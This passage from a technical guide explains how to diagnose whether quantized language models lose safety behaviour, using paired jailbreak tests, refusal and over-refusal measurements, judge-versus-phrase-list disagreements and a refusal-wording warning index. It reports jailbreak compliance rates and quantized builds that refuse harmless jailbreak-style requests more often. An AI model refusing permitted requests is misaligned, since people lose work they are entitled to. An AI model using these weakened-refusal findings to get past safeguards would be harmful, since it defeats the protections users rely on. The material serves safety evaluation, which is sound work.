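A quantized model's individual replies can differ a lot from the original's. When Kaya supplied a compliant opening, the 8-bit builds of the three models matched the original's reply token for token on only 8%, 35% and 7% of prompts. The judge's label therefore changed on 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts, although the rate of harmful replies never shifted significantly. Rerunning the original on 100 prompts gave identical text every time, so the software was not adding randomness. A tiny change in the weights can alter one early token, and the rest of the reply depends on that token.

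At 4 bits, the label changed on 18.0%, 18.5% and 8.0% of prompts, but labels can also change between two runs of the original model. When Kaya let the models choose their words partly at random, two runs of the original Qwen2.5-3B got different labels on 15.1% of prompts, while an original and a 4-bit build differed on 18.1%. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 18.9% and 19.4%. Most of these flips would have happened without quantization, so the useful check is whether they go mainly in one direction.

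Kaya's jailbreak test of Llama-3.2-3B shows how to answer it. The original complied with 180 of 400 prompts and the 4-bit build with 139.

| | Build complied | Build did not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Original complied | 126 | 54 |
| Original did not comply | 13 | 207 |

The shift depends only on the 67 prompts where the two models differed:

shift = (13 − 54) / 400 = −10.3 points

If quantization had no overall effect, each of those 67 prompts would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 54 to 13 is

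p = 2 × [C(67, 0) + C(67, 1) + … + C(67, 13)] / 2^67 ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻⁷

where C(67, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of 67. This is the exact McNemar test. The 8-bit build shifted by only −1.3 points on the same prompts, with a 95% interval from −3.8 to +1.0, so the drop at 4 bits is real.

Using the same prompts for both models also makes the estimate more precise. The standard error is

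√(54 + 13 − (54 − 13)² / 400) / 400 = 2.0 points

which gives a 95% interval of about ±4 points. With a different set of 400 prompts for each model, it would have been nearly ±7.

Even a small p-value can mislead an operator who has looked at many results. On a first set of 200 prompts, Kaya's 4-bit Qwen3-4B complied with jailbreaks 10.0 points more often than the original; 24 prompts changed towards compliance and 4 away from it. On 400 new prompts the rise was 3.8 points, which was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Effects noticed because they are large often shrink on new prompts. A non-significant result also does not prove that nothing changed. Kaya called two models equivalent only if the 90% interval for the shift lay within 5 points of zero.

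Some set-ups are much noisier than Kaya's. Prejzner's suite contained pairs of tasks with identical prompts, tools and step limits, but with random sampling off, the models gave identical output on only 100 of 180 such pairs. With sampling on, the 8-bit Bielik-11B passed 49 and 48 of 67 tasks with two random seeds and only 8 with a third. An operator who used only the third seed would have reported a collapse that had nothing to do with low precision. Prejzner used the 8-bit builds as the baseline, so the study can't show what the models lost between 16 bits and 8.

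If the build's shift is no larger than the null's, there is no good evidence that quantization caused the failure, and the original model may well have the same problem. A larger shift in one direction means the build behaves differently, but the difference could have several causes.

### 3. Score form and content separately

The operator next records whether each reply has the required form and whether its content is right. Right answers in the wrong form suggest a loss of instruction-following, while wrong answers in the right form suggest lost knowledge or a bias towards one label. The operator can then estimate how much of the lost accuracy comes from each kind of error, as in the example of the 2-bit moderation model.

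A strict scoring program can hide this distinction. In one group of Prejzner's tasks, the models had to make four tool calls and report an average temperature. The program accepted the answer only as text. Bielik-11B often returned the number 46.4 without quotation marks, and the 7B model wrapped it in an extra data structure, so the program rejected both. The table shows how many of ten tasks each build passed before and after Prejzner allowed such formatting errors.

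| Format | 11B, strict | 11B, corrected | 7B, strict | 7B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 7 |
| Q4_K_M | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Q3_K_M | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Q2_K | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under strict scoring, the 11B seems to do far better at 3 bits than at 8. After the correction it does slightly worse.

Prejzner forgave a format error only if the reply contained the right number. In simpler tasks, 31 of the 11B's failures had the same format error but a wrong value, such as 59 instead of 46.4, and would have become passes without this condition. The 7B's corrected scores are upper limits because Prejzner also forgave a rejected extra tool call in which the model confused Fahrenheit with Celsius.

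The expected answers can also be at fault. An early version of Prejzner's benchmark required exact averages such as 7.76, so a model that sensibly rounded an intermediate result to one decimal place got a slightly different figure and failed. This accounted for 14 of the 96 arithmetic failures. In that version, performance seemed to collapse between 4 and 3 bits. When Prejzner chose temperatures for which intermediate rounding made no difference, the collapse appeared between 3 and 2 bits instead.

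The program should record every fault in a reply, because many replies have more than one. Prejzner's program kept only the first label that matched, and reversing the order of its rules would have changed the label on 101 of Llama-PLLuM-8B's 140 failures.

### 4. Test harmless rules beside refusal

To test whether a build's unsafe replies have the same cause as its format failures, the operator needs to measure both obedience to harmless rules and refusal of harmful requests in that build, because a format test covers only the first. For the harmless rules, the system prompt might tell the model to answer in French, end with a reference number or never name a competitor. The harmful requests should run twice, once without a safety prompt and once with a system prompt that tells the model to decline them. Refusals without the safety prompt come from training, while any additional refusals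 with it depend on the model following a written instruction.

The table uses invented figures for two builds of the same model.

| | Refusal, no safety prompt | Refusal, safety prompt | Difference | Harmless rules obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 90% | 20 points | 92% |
| Build A | 69% | 73% | 4 points | 65% |
| Build B | 45% | 66% | 21 points | 91% |

Build A still has its trained refusals, but it breaks harmless rules and gains little from the safety prompt, as the instruction-following hypothesis predicts. Build B follows rules and benefits from the safety prompt as much as the original model does, but it has lost much of its trained refusal. An operator who tested only with a safety prompt would find both builds unsafe but could not tell why.

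The test works only if a safety prompt can noticeably raise the original model's refusal rate, which it can't if the model already refuses 99% of the requests. The harmless rules should be about as hard for the original model to follow as the refusals, since a rule it barely follows will probably fail first under any kind of damage. For models such as Qwen2.5, the run without a safety prompt also requires checking what the template's default system prompt contains. Repeating the test with only the KV cache rounded would rule out lost knowledge as the cause.

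The prompt has to state the rule, but in Prejzner's first version of the tool ban it did not. The ban appeared only in the scoring rules and a notes field, and the model received neither. Bielik-11B used tools in every run at 8, 4 and 3 bits. Four of its ten runs at 8 bits produced exactly the right answer and failed only because of the tool calls.

In an audit after releasing the benchmark, Prejzner found that the prompt was missing the ban and reran the tasks with it included. The 11B obeyed only in the rerun, so its earlier "disobedience" came from the missing sentence, but the 8-bit 7B's disobedience was real. Prejzner also repeated the old version in the same session and got identical output in all 80 runs, so the added sentence very likely caused the change.

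The 11B model's score at 8 bits rose only from zero to one task out of ten, so anyone who looked only at the scores would have concluded that stating the rule made almost no difference.

### 5. Check coherence and over-refusal

Before interpreting the rule test or the refusal test, the operator should check the build's replies to ordinary harmless prompts. A repetition count should serve as a first filter, and the judge's labels should include "incoherent". If the text is often garbled, general damage is the best explanation.

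If a quantized model still writes coherently but gives fewer harmful replies, testing it on harmless requests can show whether it has become more cautious. Kaya used 250 plainly worded harmless requests from XSTest, a test of exaggerated caution, and 210 harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks. The table shows the change at 4 bits, in points.

| Model | Harmful jailbreaks: complied | Plain harmless requests: refused | Jailbreak-style harmless requests: refused |
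|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −2.3 | −6.4 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −10.3 | −0.4 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +3.8 | +1.2 | −8.6 |

Llama-3.2-3B's extra refusals appeared only on requests that looked like jailbreaks, so a test with only plain requests would have missed them. If the build had only lost the ability to follow long, elaborate prompts, it would probably have given more confused or irrelevant replies to harmless requests, not more refusals. Qwen3-4B instead refused fewer harmless jailbreak-style requests and possibly complied with more harmful ones.

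This evidence is suggestive at best. Kaya did not plan the test with jailbreak-style harmless requests in advance, and the result for Llama rests on 22 changed responses, 17 towards refusal and 5 away from it.

### 6. Read the replies on which the phrase list and the judge disagree

A list of refusal phrases and a judge model make different mistakes, so the replies they label differently are the most worth reading. Banterhearts gives both measures for every build in Kadadekar's comparison.

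| Model | Refusal by phrase list | Refusal by judge | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, original | 58.6% | 70.0% | 11 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | 3.2% | 41.9% | 39 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, original | 93.6% | 100.0% | 6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Q2_K | 36.8% | 97.7% | 61 |

For Phi-2 under GPTQ, the gap is 38.75 points before rounding. Refusal fell by 55 points according to the phrase list but by only 28 according to the judge, so about half of the apparent loss depends on how refusal is measured. For Llama-3.2-1B at Q2_K, refusal fell by 57 points according to the phrase list but by only about 2 according to the judge.

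Changes in the wording of refusals explain some of these gaps. Banterhearts reports that the most common opening of Llama-3.2-1B's refusals changed from "I can't assist with" to "I can't fulfill that" under GPTQ, and to "I can't provide instructions" under AWQ. The judge may also be wrong. Banterhearts suggests that it may have counted some of Phi-2's garbled replies at Q2_K as refusals, so a person has to read the replies to find the cause of a gap.

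Kaya read every pair of replies to which the judge had given different labels, because reading a random sample would waste effort on replies that nobody disputes. Kaya also read 25 random pairs that the judge had called harmful in both models and 25 that it had called harmful in neither. The two replies in each pair appeared in random order, with nothing to show which model had written them. Kaya then weighted each group's results in proportion to the group's size.

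This saves work but can leave a wide margin of error. For Qwen2.5-3B, the judge found neither reply harmful on 393 of 562 prompts, so each of the 25 pairs sampled from that group represented about 16 prompts. If Kaya found a difference in one of those pairs that the judge had missed, the estimated shift would move by 2.8 points. That helps explain why Kaya's own estimate of a 19.4-point increase in harmful replies has such a wide interval. Sampling more pairs from that group would be the best way to narrow it.

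Letting the replies finish also helps. Kaya and the judge disagreed on 27.9% of the replies that reached the 128-token limit, but on only 12.9% of those that ended earlier. Many of the cut-off replies began like a refusal, started to comply and then stopped. Kaya tended to count these as harmful, while the judge tended to do so only if they contained the harmful content itself.

### A warning score based on refusal wording

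Kadadekar uses changes in wording to decide which builds need a full safety test. The Refusal Template Stability Index, or RTSI, compares four features of the build's refusals with the original's:

- the share that begin with the most common opening
- the share with an opening that no other refusal has
- the entropy of the openings, which is higher when refusals are spread more evenly over many of them
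- the average length in tokens

The index ignores the direction of each change and rescales its size to a number φ between 0 and 1, using the smallest and largest changes among the 45 compressed builds. It then adds them up:

RTSI = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

Each feature's weight w is proportional to the strength of its correlation with lost refusal. A score below 0.10 means low risk, and 0.40 or more means high risk. The GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.43. In that build, the share of the most common opening fell by 33.5 points, the share of unique openings rose by 40.5 points, and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens.

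The index put 23 of the 45 builds in the low-risk group. All ten builds that had lost refusal while keeping their text quality were among the other 22. The share of unique openings alone identified nine of the ten, so the other three features added only one.

These results probably overstate how well the index works, because Kadadekar set the weights and the cutoffs on the same 45 builds. When Kadadekar left out one build at a time and recalculated the weights from the other 44, the index still caught all ten. But other builds of the same model remained in the calculation, and the features and cutoffs stayed the same. Kadadekar looked for public data to test the index on but found none suitable.

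The index also becomes unreliable when few refusals remain. The phrase list matched only about seven refusals among 220 replies from Phi-2 under GPTQ, and Banterhearts reports that their most common opening was "answer 1 research and identify", which is not a refusal. A high score is a reason to test a build, but it doesn't show whether the model is refusing in new words or has stopped refusing. Kadadekar also warns that a low score doesn't prove a build is safe.

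### Comparing output probabilities

Instead of reading replies, one can compare the probabilities that the two models give to every possible next token. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, use two measures of the difference. The first is total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|

P(v) and Q(v) are the probabilities that the original and the build give to token v, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. A distance of 0.25 means that a quarter of the probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The second measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares each distribution with their average M = (P + Q) / 2:

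JSD(P, Q) = ½ × Σ P(v) log₂(P(v) / M(v)) + ½ × Σ Q(v) log₂(Q(v) / M(v))

Both measures run from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no token in common.

Suppose the forum's original model gives "safe" a probability of 60%, "unsafe" 30% and "Respectful" 10%. One build changes these to 20%, 10% and 70%. The total variation distance is ½ × (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.6) = 0.6, but "safe" is still twice as likely as "unsafe". Probability has moved from both labels to "Respectful", which points to a format failure. Another build gives 30%, 60% and 10%. The distance is only 0.3, but the preferred label has changed, which is a content failure. Diagnosing the failure therefore requires both the distance and the relative probabilities of the labels.

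Qamar and colleagues found that accuracy can stay level while these distances grow. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Teuken-7B's accuracy fell only from 68.9% to 68.7% in the 4-bit format Q4_0, but the total variation distance was 0.56. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-1B gave the same answer to every question at every precision down to Q2_K, so their accuracy stayed at 62.2% with no flips. A moderation model that labelled every message "safe" would look just as stable, so it helps to count how often a build gives each label.

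The distance does not show whether the change matters. Qamar and colleagues measured it only for the first token after the prompt, in base models without chat training, and they state that it does not establish correctness or safety. A model might start its answer with a different word and still say the same thing. The distance also does not show the direction of the change, so a build that refuses more and one that refuses less can have the same distance.

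A small difference on ordinary text does not rule out a change in safety behavior either. Kaya's copy of Llama-3.2-3B with half the normal rounding error lost only 0.005 nats per token on harmless replies, probably too little to show up in a perplexity check, but its jailbreak compliance rate fell by 5.8 percentage points. Measuring the distance on the safety prompts themselves might have revealed the change, but only the replies would show whether compliance had risen or fallen.

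### Symptoms and deciding tests

| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes the user's next message | Wrong template, faulty software or damaged weights | Match the tokens, then expand the rounded weights to 16 bits and rerun |
| Even harmless replies are garbled | Failed conversion or general incoherence | Measure the probability of the original's harmless replies, then rebuild with another method |
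| Many labels change but the rate does not | Ordinary instability | Run the paired test beside an 8-bit build |
| The right answer appears in the wrong form | Loss of instruction-following or an over-strict scoring program | Rescore the same replies for content, then compare with the original |
| The form is valid but the label is wrong | Lost knowledge or a bias towards one label | Count how often each label appears, then ask for the same facts in another format |
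| The model breaks a rule in every run | The prompt may not contain the rule | Inspect the exact prompt, then rerun with the rule stated |
| Harmless rules fail while refusal holds without a safety prompt | Loss of instruction-following | Measure how many refusals a safety prompt adds |
| Harmless rules hold while refusal falls | Specific damage to refusal | Repeat on new harmful requests, with and without a safety prompt |
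| Harmful replies become rarer | More caution or less ability | Try harmless requests in the same style, counting refusals and incoherent replies separately |
| The phrase list shows a loss of refusal but the judge does not | New refusal wording or garbled text | Read the disputed replies without knowing which model wrote them |
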